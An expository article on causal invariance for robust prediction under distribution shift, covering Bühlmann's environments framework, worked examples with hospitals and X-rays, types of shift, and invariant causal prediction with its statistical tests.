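# Invariance and causal structure for robust prediction under distribution shift

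## Why a predictor can fail on data from a new source

A predictor is a rule that estimates a quantity of interest (the target, written Y) from measurements (the features, written X). The features might be the pixels of a chest X-ray, and the target whether the patient has pneumonia. Predictors that do well on the data their builders collected often do worse on data from another hospital, a later year, another country or, for hate speech detectors, another social media platform. Peter Bühlmann of ETH Zürich and his co-authors have worked on one response, which is to look for relationships between features and target that stay the same across several known sources, because such relationships are more likely to hold in a new one. The main candidate is the relationship between a target and its causes.

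### Risk, environments and pooled training

A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. For a numerical target, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution from which the cases come. Builders can't compute the risk exactly because they don't know that distribution, so they minimise the average loss on their training data and hope that the risk will be low too. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain that this hope is justified when the class of candidate predictors is not too rich for the amount of data, and when training cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. They warn that if the data violate the second condition, a low training loss is no longer a good reason to expect low risk.

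Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, makes room for more than one distribution. His data come from several environments, meaning known sources or conditions of collection: ten countries, for instance, or successive blocks of time in an economic series. The predictor then has to work in a larger set of environments, such as all the countries in the world, or the future as well as the past. It has a separate risk in each of them, and its worst-case risk is the largest of these over a stated set. For a linear predictor with weights b, the aim is to choose b so as to minimise

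max over e of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²],

where e runs over all the environments in the larger set, including those that contributed no data. A difference between the data behind a predictor and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift.

Most practitioners fit a model by pooling all the data, without regard to environment, and minimising the average error. This is called pooled training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90 per cent in another's. A model fitted to the pooled pictures can do well by treating green as a sign of a cow, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Pooling discards the difference between the two percentages, which was a hint that the background is unreliable.

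A similar failure occurred with real X-rays. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on pooled images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new images from the same two systems, it reached an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. At a third system, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815. That figure is imprecise because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

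Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of images from one training hospital, Mount Sinai, and 1.2 per cent from the other, NIH. A network could recognise the hospital system from the image alone more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. To test whether the network exploited this, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network performed as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its performance improved on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The visual signature of a hospital is an unstable feature, meaning that its relationship with the target differs between environments. Many authors call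 such features spurious, although the correlation is real within the pooled data.

### Causes, effects and hidden confounders

To judge which relationships will survive a change of source, one needs some account of how the data arise. A structural equation model is such an account. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that is independent of them. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, use drinking and reaction time as an example, which one can write as

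reaction time := f(alcohol, noise).

The sign ":=" marks an assignment, so the equation does not work in reverse. Switching people to non-alcoholic beer speeds up their reactions, but speeding up their reactions with a louder signal does not change what they drank.

The variables on the right-hand side of the target's equation are its direct causes, or parents. Whether a cause is direct depends on the list of variables. If researchers also record the brain activity through which alcohol acts, brain activity becomes the direct cause of reaction time and alcohol becomes an indirect cause.

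Effects of the target can also be excellent features. Doctors infer a disease from its symptoms, and much of machine learning likewise infers a cause from its effects. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call this anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the software infers the intention from the image.

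A feature can also predict the target without being its cause or its effect. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest that economic factors drive both. Unmeasured factors that influence both the features and the target are called hidden confounders.

In an unchanging environment, someone who only wants to predict has little need to know why a feature correlates with the target. The number of storks in a country helps to predict its birth rate, whatever the reason, as Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) note. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) adds the example of a government that reads this correlation causally and imports storks in a failed attempt to raise the birth rate. The policy would also make the predictor's forecasts too high, because it would increase the number of storks without changing the number of births. An intervention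 on a feature creates a new environment, where a predictor that relies on a non-causal correlation can fail even if it is used only for prediction.

If a change of environment leaves the target's own equation and noise distribution unchanged, then the distribution of the target given all its direct causes also stays the same, however much the causes or any other variables change. This is because the equation and the noise fully determine that distribution. Bühlmann traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The result requires the target's own equation to stay the same, and in practice it often changes.

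### Three kinds of shift

A change of source can alter the features, the proportions of the classes, or the relationship between features and target.

Covariate shift usually means that the distribution of the features, P(X), changes while the distribution of the target given the features, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training data from one social media platform and test data from another. Covariate shift is expected when the features cause the target and the environment acts only on the features. It can still make predictions less accurate, because a model fitted to limited data tends to be a simple function that fits well where the training cases were dense, and the new cases may lie elsewhere (Schölkopf et al., 2012).

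The class proportions P(Y) can change while P(X | Y), the distribution of features within each class, stays fixed. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift, and it is natural in anticausal prediction. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor whose training data, collected up to August, contain 0.1 per cent positive cases. In January it flags 5 per cent of patients. Suppose that 5 per cent is the true January rate, and that 80 per cent of pneumonia patients and 10 per cent of everyone else cough. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia is 0.8 per cent in the training data and about 30 per cent in January, although the disease produces the same symptoms in both. A predictor fitted in August would therefore badly underestimate the risk in January. Anyone who can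 estimate the new proportions can correct this fairly easily by redoing the calculation.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, as in the example of the coughing patients, but P(X | Y) stays the same and can be used to correct the predictor. Without a stable distribution like this, old data may be a poor guide to the new relationship between X and Y. One source of concept shift is the label mechanism, the process that turns the causes of the target into its value, including the rules and people that assign labels. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) mentions food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states, so two identical households can have different outcomes.

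Distribution shift can also come from a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that influences both X and Y. If the confounder's distribution differs between environments, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together. Reddy and colleagues simulate a case in which Y rises with X inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. They conclude that under this kind of shift, adding features that carry information about the confounder can improve predictions in new environments even if those features don't cause Y, which is a reason not to choose features for stability alone.

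How common each shift is depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the features are the main kind of shift in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, while changes in the relationship are common in tables of data, where important variables are often missing. Hospital records contain a mixture of the two. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) transferred models between intensive care units in Dresden and the United States to predict death, length of stay and readmission. Some features had the same physiological relationship with the outcome in both places, but others reflected how a particular hospital collects its data, which risked making the transfer fail. Complex models lost more performance than simple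 ones.

A drop in performance does not by itself show which shift caused it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained X-ray classifiers at NIH and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. With its alarm threshold left at the NIH setting, one network detected 42.4 per cent of edema cases at NIH and 0.8 per cent (one of 121) at Stanford. Label shift alone cannot explain this drop, even though edema was far more common in the Stanford data, because label shift leaves the images of edema patients unchanged and so would not alter the share of them above a fixed threshold. Something else must have changed, perhaps the mix of X-ray views or the labels, which came from a panel of radiologists at Stanford and from written reports at NIH. Much of the failure came from the threshold, since the network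 could still rank patients. Its average AUC over eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824, and over the ten findings testable in Hanoi it rose.

### An example with two features

The mechanism is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand. The following example adapts one by Arjovsky and colleagues, who vary the noise in different places. Let

Y := X1 + N, where N has variance 1,
X2 := Y + M, where M has variance t.

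All the noise terms are independent, with mean zero. For example, Y could be the severity of a poisoning, X1 the dose, and X2 a reading from a bedside instrument. The dose causes the severity, which causes the reading. Instrument quality differs between hospitals, so t depends on the environment. It is 0.25 in environment A, 1 in B, and 9 in a new environment with no training data.

Consider a linear predictor aX1 + bX2. Substituting the two equations, its error is

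Y − aX1 − bX2 = (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N − bM.

The best choice of a, whatever b is, removes the first term, so a = 1 − b. Two independent noise terms remain, and the mean squared error is

**(1 − b)² + b²t.**

The first part is the error from putting too little weight on the reading, and the second is the error from instrument noise. Their sum is smallest at b = 1/(1 + t). With equal sample sizes from A and B, pooled least squares behaves as if t were the average, 0.625. That gives b = 1/1.625, or about 0.615, so the pooled predictor is 0.385 X1 + 0.615 X2.

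| Mean squared error | A (t = 0.25) | B (t = 1) | New (t = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled predictor, 0.385 X1 + 0.615 X2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 3.56 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best weights for that environment | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In hospitals A and B, the pooled predictor is far more accurate than the dose alone, and a test on new patients from those hospitals would confirm this. In the new environment, its error is more than three times that of the dose alone. The reading is still somewhat informative there (bottom row), but the best weight for it is 0.1, and the pooled predictor uses 0.615.

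Nothing in the example changed how the dose affects the patient, so the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in all three environments. The distribution of Y given both features is not. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives an everyday parallel. If a car will not start, learning that the battery is fine makes a broken starter more likely, because a dead battery and a broken starter are both possible causes of the failure. Severity and instrument noise are likewise causes of the reading, so what a high reading implies about severity depends on how noisy the instrument is. Weichwald and Peters describe the same problem in brain research, where each test subject is an environment. Using an effect of the target as an additional feature improves prediction for one person but can worsen it for another.

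By the formula, the pooled predictor beats the stable predictor, X1 alone, whenever t is below 2.25, so a builder who is sure that t will stay below that value for every instrument should keep using the reading. If t can grow without bound, b = 0 is the only weight that keeps the worst-case risk finite. X1 alone also fails if the new hospital treats its patients with an antidote that halves the effect of each unit of dose, because the antidote changes the equation for Y itself.

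The example gave the equations, but a real dataset does not identify dose as a cause and reading as an effect. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen stress that passive observation of two correlated variables cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions. Comparing the environments gives a clue. Least squares on both features gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in A but 0.5 and 0.5 in B, whereas least squares on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 and an error of 1 in both. The remaining problem is how to find the stable predictor with dozens of features and limited data when the causes are unknown.

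## Choosing environments and stating what may change between them

Before searching for stable features, someone building a predictor must decide which batches of data to compare and which future changes the predictor must withstand. Bühlmann keeps these decisions separate. Let F be his larger set of environments, over which the predictor should have low worst-case risk.

If F could contain anything, no data would help, because a future environment might reverse every relationship seen so far. Bühlmann therefore limits F with two conditions:

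- An environment does not act directly on the target.
- An environment does not change the mechanism that leads from the features to the target.

He also hopes the distribution of the features will differ between the observed environments, because more variation makes the causes easier to identify.

In the poisoning example, a hospital with higher doses or a noisier instrument satisfies both conditions. A hospital that gives an antidote changes the mechanism. If patients arrive later at one hospital than at the others, and so are sicker at every dose, that hospital directly affects severity unless the builder records the delay as a feature.

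Formally, the two conditions become one assumption. In every environment e of F,

Yᵉ := f(direct causesᵉ, εᵉ),

where the function f is always the same, and the noise εᵉ always has the same distribution and is independent of the direct causes. The features may follow any distribution. Nobody can test this assumption in an environment that has supplied no data, so the builder has to defend it from knowledge of how the data arise.

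### Why the direct causes form an invariant set

An invariant set is a set of features given which the target has the same conditional distribution in every environment considered. Under Bühlmann's assumption, the direct causes form such a set. Let x be any value of the direct causes. Then

P(Yᵉ ≤ y | direct causes = x)
= P(f(x, εᵉ) ≤ y | direct causes = x)
= P(f(x, εᵉ) ≤ y)
= P(f(x, ε) ≤ y).

The first step substitutes the equation for Y. The second holds because the noise is independent of the direct causes, and the third because the noise has the same distribution everywhere. The last line does not depend on e, which completes the proof. Bühlmann calls it trivial, since the result follows almost directly from the assumption.

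Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, prove the linear version and point out that an environment may even change the causal links among the features, provided that the target's equation stays the same. However, the result requires the complete set of direct causes. If severity depends on both age and dose, and one hospital has older patients, a regression on dose alone will have a different intercept there, even though dose is a genuine cause.

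A set of features can be invariant without being causal. Weichwald and Peters construct a system in which two environments differ only in the weight that links one feature to another. The target's direct causes form an invariant set, but so does another set that gives a non-causal model. Both sets still predict well in a third environment where the same weight moves further. They conclude that invariance is always relative to the changes considered. Someone who only wants to predict the target can use either set, as long as future environments differ only in that weight.

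Economists developed these ideas first. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) describes a model that Haavelmo published in 1943, with equations for consumption, private investment and income. To work out what would happen if a government used spending and taxes to hold income at a chosen level, Haavelmo added government expenditure to the income equation and left the other two unchanged. According to Pearl, all current formalisms of causal inference rest on changing one equation and leaving the rest intact. Economists called a relationship autonomous if it could hold despite such changes. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the record of a meeting that Haavelmo attended, credits the concept to Ragnar Frisch, who applied it to parameters that stay the same when other things change.

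Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. A speaker in the *Study week* discussion remarked that researchers had also reasoned in reverse, using invariance to judge the direction of a causal relationship, and said that H. Working made the first attempt in 1934. Bühlmann therefore overstates the novelty of his 2016 paper with Peters and Meinshausen when he writes that nobody had considered the reverse inference before it. He also suggests that large datasets have made invariance easier to detect. The 2016 paper added a general procedure for many candidate features, built on a statistical test for invariance, that limits the probability of a false causal claim.

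Economics also supplied a well-known objection in 1976, when Robert Lucas blamed the failed forecasts of large economic models on equations that changed when policy changed. Pearl replies that a modeller should include a policy's side effects in the model. That helps only if the modeller can foresee them. Weichwald and Peters think the problem is worse in economics, where people can adapt to a new policy, than in brain research, where they expect many mechanisms to change slowly or moderately.

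### Worst-case squared error under arbitrarily strong shifts

The link between causes and worst-case risk is easiest to prove for a linear model,

Yᵉ = Xᵉβ + εᵉ,

in which β is zero for every feature that is not a direct cause, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². If a predictor uses weights b, its error is Xᵉ(β − b) + εᵉ. With b = β, only the noise remains, so the risk is σ² in every environment.

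Now suppose that b differs from β, even slightly. Bühlmann's conditions allow an environment that fixes the features of every case at k(β − b), where k is any number, because fixing the features does not alter the target's equation. The mean squared error there is

**k²‖β − b‖⁴ + σ²,**

where ‖β − b‖ is the length of the vector β − b. This grows without limit as k grows. Every choice of weights except β therefore has an infinite worst-case risk, whether it gives some weight to a feature that is not a cause or the wrong weight to one that is.

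The pooled predictor in the poisoning example was 0.385 times the dose plus 0.615 times the reading. Suppose the dose has mean zero and variance 1, and a broken instrument shows 10 for every patient. The pooled predictor's mean squared error is then about 39. If the instrument shows 100 instead, the error is about 3,800. Predicting from the dose alone gives an error of 1 in both cases.

*Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear relationships of the form Y := μ(X) + ε. It proves that μ is the only function whose risk is the same under all interventions on the features, and the only one that minimizes the worst-case risk. The result also holds for losses other than squared error that depend only on the difference between prediction and outcome, such as the quantile loss.

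Their theorem holds even when a hidden confounder makes the noise depend on the features, because the error of μ is the noise itself, and interventions on the features do not change its distribution. With such a confounder, however, the distribution of Y given its observed causes may differ between environments, so a search for invariant sets can fail to find μ. Pooled regression will generally fail to find it too.

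All of this assumes that shifts can be arbitrarily strong. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) notes that a fully invariant predictor is optimal only under that assumption. When shifts are bounded, like the instrument noise in the poisoning example, a predictor that gives some weight to an unstable feature can have a lower worst-case risk than the invariant one.

### Classifiers

A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, so no shift can make it infinite, and the argument for stable features has to take another form. Let Y be 0 or 1, and suppose that P(Y = 1 | stable features = x) equals the same function p(x) in every environment. The best rule based on these features predicts 1 when p(x) is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For cases with features x, it is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Its error rate in environment e is the average of this quantity over the cases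 that occur there:

**errorᵉ = Eᵉ[min(p(X), 1 − p(X))] ≤ 1/2.**

A change of environment alters how often each x occurs, but it cannot raise the average above one half, because every value being averaged is at most one half.

A rule built on an unstable feature has no such ceiling. Suppose staff at the training hospitals put a red sticker on the files of 99 per cent of patients with a disease and 1 per cent of patients without it. At a new hospital these percentages are swapped, because staff there use red stickers to mark patients whom doctors have cleared. A rule that predicts disease from the sticker is wrong for 1 per cent of patients at the training hospitals and 99 per cent at the new one. The sticker is just as informative at the new hospital, and a few labelled cases from there would be enough for the builder to reverse the rule, but the builder has none.

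The stable rule also has the lowest worst-case error if F is broad enough to include an environment where every case has the value of x that maximizes min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) and all other features are pure noise. No rule can do better than the stable rule in that environment, and the stable rule's error is no higher in any other. This guarantee may be of little use, though. If p(x) is one half for some x, the worst-case error is one half, the same as for a coin toss.

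The error rate of a stable classifier can vary between environments, unlike the risk of the causal coefficients in the linear model. Suppose p(x) is 0.05 or 0.95 for clear cases and 0.6 for ambiguous ones. Where 10 per cent of cases are ambiguous, the stable classifier errs on 8.5 per cent of all cases. Where 80 per cent are ambiguous, it errs on 33 per cent, although p(x) has not changed. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) also reports simulations in which the accuracy of an ideal predictor, derived from the new distribution itself, changed with the strength of the shift because the task became easier or harder. A fall in accuracy in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relied on unstable features, unless one also knows how well the best possible predictor would do there.

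### Predicted probabilities

Many predictors report probabilities instead of a single answer. Henzi and colleagues show that this makes a constant risk harder to achieve. They judge a forecast by a strictly proper score, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. An example is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the density) that the forecast gave to what happened. Their model is

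Y := μ(X1) + σ(X2)ε,

where ε follows a standard normal distribution, X1 moves the outcome up or down, and X2 controls its spread. The causal forecast is the distribution that Y would have if someone set the features to given values. Suppose that μ can take any value and σ any positive value, and that environments may set X1 and X2 freely. Henzi and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score then gives the causal forecast the same expected penalty in all environments.

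A strictly proper score must give some correct forecasts a higher expected penalty than others. To see why, suppose that every correct normal forecast had the same expected penalty, c. Draw m from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draw Y from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. Over both draws, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the forecast "mean 0, variance 2" is correct and its expected penalty should be c. But for each particular m that forecast is wrong, so its expected penalty is above c, and so is the average over all m, which is a contradiction.

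With the logarithmic score, doubling σ for every case adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the causal forecast's expected penalty. Henzi and colleagues keep this penalty constant by restricting the shifts. For the logarithmic score, it is enough that the shifts leave the average of log σ(X2) unchanged.

A classifier's probabilities behave similarly. The expected logarithmic penalty of a correct p(x) changes with the mix of cases, though it never exceeds 0.69. By contrast, a predictor that is 99 per cent sure of whatever the sticker indicates has an expected penalty of about 4.6 at the hospital that reversed the stickers. A builder should therefore not choose a predictor only because its penalty is the most equal across environments, since the correct one may fail that test. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) counts only two earlier studies of robust probabilistic prediction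 in the causal literature.

### How to split the data

Model builders usually create environments by splitting their data by source, period or population. Weichwald and Peters add that separate experiments can serve as environments if they involve the same mechanism. For example, one experiment might compare alcoholic with non-alcoholic beer, and another might compare Burgundy with grape juice. The two can serve as environments if brain activity affects reaction time in the same way in both.

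Someone building a model does not have to know what distinguishes the environments. Peters and colleagues allow environments to come from a known intervention, an intervention on unknown variables, or data collected under changed conditions. Bühlmann describes a yeast study with 160 measurements of unmodified cells and 1,479 of cells with a single gene deleted. Because the researchers measured each deletion only once, they put all 1,479 measurements into one environment and the unmodified cells into another, a split Bühlmann calls crude but valid.

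Merging environments is safe in the sense that a relationship that holds in each of them also holds in the mixture, but it loses information. In the poisoning example, the difference between the least-squares weights in hospitals A and B is the only sign that the reading is unstable, and it disappears when the hospitals are merged. Splitting the data very finely leaves too few cases in each environment to reveal a real difference. Peters and colleagues suggest fixing the grouping in advance or trying several groupings and correcting for the extra tests.

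Whether a variable should define environments or serve as a feature is not always clear. Yao (2021), in *A Bayesian reflection of "Invariance, Causality and Robustness"*, raises the question for a survey of ten countries and concludes that someone has to decide. The decision can depend on where the predictor will be used. If country is a feature, the predictor can learn that the target is generally higher in one country than another, but this doesn't help in an eleventh country. Using country to define environments prepares the predictor for a new country, but it requires assuming that country influences the target only through the other features.

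**Splitting the data by a consequence of the target is a mistake.** Suppose the builder has data from only one hospital and divides the patients by whether their instrument reading was high or low. Among patients with the same dose, those with high readings tend to be sicker, so the relationship between dose and severity differs between the groups and the dose looks unstable. The reading looks stable because a patient's exact reading already determines the group, so knowing the group adds no information about severity. Based on this comparison, the builder would reject the dose, which is a cause of severity, and accept the reading, which is an effect of it.

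Splitting on severity is no better. Suppose dose and noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and doctors admit exactly the patients whose severity is above 0. At a dose of 0, the average severity is 0.8 among admitted patients and −0.8 among the others, although the dose affects everyone in the same way. Less obvious versions of this mistake are easy to make, for example by treating wards as environments when doctors assign patients to wards by how ill they are.

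Peters and colleagues prove that a split is valid if it uses a variable that the target does not influence, directly or indirectly, such as one fixed before the target arose. Bühlmann recommends blocks of consecutive time because the target cannot influence the date. These blocks can still violate his conditions if a new treatment or a new definition of the disease changes the target's equation between blocks.

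**Splitting the data is uninformative if the distribution is the same in every part.** If a builder divides the patients of hospital A at random, least squares gives the dose and the reading weights of about 0.2 and 0.8 in both halves, so the unstable reading looks stable. More generally, Peters and colleagues point out that no causes can be identified from a single environment or from several identical ones. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes that are identifiable in principle.

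The environments also have to differ in the ways that future environments may differ. For example, two hospitals might use the same type of instrument, with a noise variance of 0.25, but receive patients with very different doses. The best weights are again 0.2 and 0.8 in both, because they depend only on the noise in the severity and in the instrument. This predictor is stable across two clearly different environments, but in a third hospital, where the instrument's noise variance is 9, its mean squared error is 5.8, compared with 1 for the dose alone. The builder should therefore list the possible differences and look for data in which each one already occurs.

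Sometimes no set of features is stable across the chosen environments. Weichwald and Peters give three possible reasons. The model may contain the wrong variables, which a further search among the features may fix. An important variable may be missing from the data, or the environment may act directly on the target, and they see no general remedy for either case. A model builder who can return to the data source may still be able to measure the missing variable, such as the antidote or the delay before treatment.

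### Anticausal prediction and changing class proportions

Bühlmann's conditions suit features that cause the target. When the features are all effects of the target, they include no direct causes, so the proof above covers only the empty set of features and shows only that P(Y) is the same in every environment. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another and the only features are X-ray images, the conditions fail because the environment affects the target other than through the features.

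Class proportions can differ between environments without violating the conditions. If doses are higher at one hospital, more of its patients will be severely ill, but severity given the dose is unchanged. A difference in proportions violates the conditions when it is larger than the measured causes can explain.

Which case applies depends on what the recorded target is. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal if the target is the digit the writer intended. If the target is instead the digit an annotator saw in the image, the image causes the label. The annotator's instructions are then part of the label mechanism, and instructions that differ between sources, as they may between social media platforms, violate the condition that the mechanism stays the same.

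Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect is unrelated to how often each value of the cause occurs. A change in one then gives no reason to expect a change in the other. This is why covariate shift is natural when the features are the causes, and label shift when the target is the cause. The general form of the correction for label shift is

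P′(y | x) = P(x | y) P′(y) / Σ P(x | y′) P′(y′),

where the prime on P marks the new environment and the sum runs over all classes y′. With two classes, this multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the new class odds to the old ones. Suppose that a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives someone a 90 per cent chance of being sick, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 5 per cent of patients are sick, the odds become 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, and the chance falls to 32 per cent.

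With only unlabelled cases from the new environment, a model builder can see that P(X) has changed but not why. In anticausal prediction, the shift may come from P(Y) or from P(X | Y), and Schölkopf and colleagues need further assumptions, for instance about the form of the noise, to tell which one changed.

Anticausal prediction also calls for a different kind of stable predictor. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates a 2021 theorem by Veitch and colleagues about predictors whose output for a case would be the same if the case had come from another source. In the anticausal setting, such a predictor's output is independent of the source once the true class is fixed, so its rates of missed cases and false alarms are equal across sources. If it misses 10 per cent of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of other patients, its overall error is 6.7 per cent at Mount Sinai, where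 34.2 per cent of images show pneumonia, and 5.1 per cent at NIH, where 1.2 per cent do. Its error stays between 5 and 10 per cent whatever the class proportions.

When the features cause the target and the data are free of selection effects, the theorem instead implies that the predictor's output has the same overall distribution in every source. Imposing that property on the anticausal pneumonia problem would be a mistake, because the predictor would have to flag the same share of patients at Mount Sinai and at NIH, although pneumonia was almost thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images.

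## Finding stable features with invariant causal prediction

If the environments satisfy the two conditions above, the direct causes of the target form an invariant set. Peters and colleagues used this fact to develop invariant causal prediction (ICP), a search procedure that does not require the user to know which features are causes. ICP limits the probability of selecting a feature that is not a cause, but it often selects few features or none.

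### The search over subsets

ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the target has the same distribution given that subset in all the observed environments.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 0.05. The level is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a hypothesis that is true.
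3. Return the features that belong to all the kept subsets.

The poisoning example has two features, the dose X1 and the instrument reading X2, so there are four subsets. As before, the instrument's noise variance is 0.25 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. Suppose the variance of the dose also differs, at 1 in A and 4 in B. With unlimited data, a separate regression in each hospital gives the following results.

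| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y 2 | variance of Y 5 | No |
| X2 | slope 0.89, residual variance 0.22 | slope 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | No |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.2 and 0.8, residual variance 0.2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | No |
| X1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |

Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns the dose.

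Now suppose that the variance of the dose is 1 in both hospitals. The variance of Y is then 2 in both, so both the empty set and {X1} pass. They share no features, so ICP returns no features, although the dose is still a cause. ICP can identify a cause only if leaving it out makes the target behave differently across environments. Differences between instruments can show that the reading is unstable, but not that the dose is a cause.

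### What the guarantee covers

If the environments satisfy the two conditions and the test is valid, then

**P(output ⊆ direct causes) ≥ 1 − α.**

The proof relies on the full set of direct causes being one of the subsets that ICP tests. Because this set is invariant, the test rejects it with probability at most α. If ICP keeps it, every returned feature is a direct cause, because ICP returns only features that belong to every kept subset. Errors about other subsets cannot change this, so ICP does not need to correct for the number of subsets it tests.

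Bühlmann points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee power, the probability of finding the real causes. A procedure that always returned nothing would satisfy the same inequality. Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings. ICP selected a false cause in at most about 5 per cent of datasets, as intended, while every other method had an error rate of at least 40 per cent in some settings. In 23 settings, ICP had the highest rate of finding exactly the right causes, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise had the highest rate in 54.

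In the published discussion of the paper, the statistician Philip Dawid objected that invariance across the observed environments is no reason to expect it in a new one. Peters and colleagues replied with a more general theorem. If a set of features is invariant across a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then the output of ICP is a subset of that set with probability at least 1 − α. This does not fully answer Dawid, because we still have to assume that such a set exists.

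The features ICP returns are not necessarily safe to use in a predictor, because they may be only some of the direct causes, and an incomplete set of causes need not be invariant. For prediction, it is better to look at the kept subsets. In the version of the example with equal dose variances, ICP returns no features, but it keeps the empty set, which has a mean squared error of 2, and {X1}, which has an error of 1. The second predicts better, but ICP's guarantee does not cover this choice, and a subset may have passed only because there were too few data to reject it.

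### Tests for linear relationships

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues offer two tests. One is based on a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. For each environment, it fits a least-squares regression to the data from all the other environments and predicts the target in the one left out. Let D be the vector of the n prediction errors there, and let σ̂² be the noise variance estimated from the other environments. If the coefficients and noise variance are the same everywhere, then

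DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂²n)

follows an F distribution, a standard reference distribution for ratios of variances. The matrix Σ allows for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. ICP rejects the subset if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

The other test is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as in the other environments combined, ignoring the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. In the poisoning example, the pooled regression on both features leaves residual variances of 0.24 in A and 0.53 in B. With ten patients per hospital, a test of equal variances at the 5 per cent level would detect that difference in only about one sample in five.

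Comparing pooled residuals can also miss a large difference between environments. Suppose that Y rises by 2 for each unit of X in one environment and falls by 1 in the other, and that X is symmetric around zero with the same distribution in both. With equal numbers of cases, the pooled slope is 0.5. The residuals are then 1.5X plus noise in one environment and −1.5X plus noise in the other, which have identical distributions. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, describe this weakness and suggest also checking whether the residuals are correlated with the features within each environment.

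### Tests for nonlinear relationships

If the true relationship is curved and the test assumes a straight line, every subset typically fails and ICP returns nothing. Heinze-Deml and colleagues show that the result can be worse. In one of their examples, the environment shifts X1, and

Y := X1 + 0.5X1² + N,
X2 := Y − X1 + 0.5X1² + M,

where N and M are independent Gaussian noise terms with equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² + N + M. Anyone who knows X1 and X2 therefore knows N + M, and the best guess for N is half of it. The best prediction of Y is

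X1 + 0.5X1² + 0.5(X2 − X1²) = X1 + 0.5X2.

The squared terms cancel, so the regression on both features is linear and the same in every environment. The regression on X1 alone is curved, so a linear test rejects the true set of causes. With enough data, ICP returns both features, although X2 is an effect of Y. The cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, so this failure should be rare.

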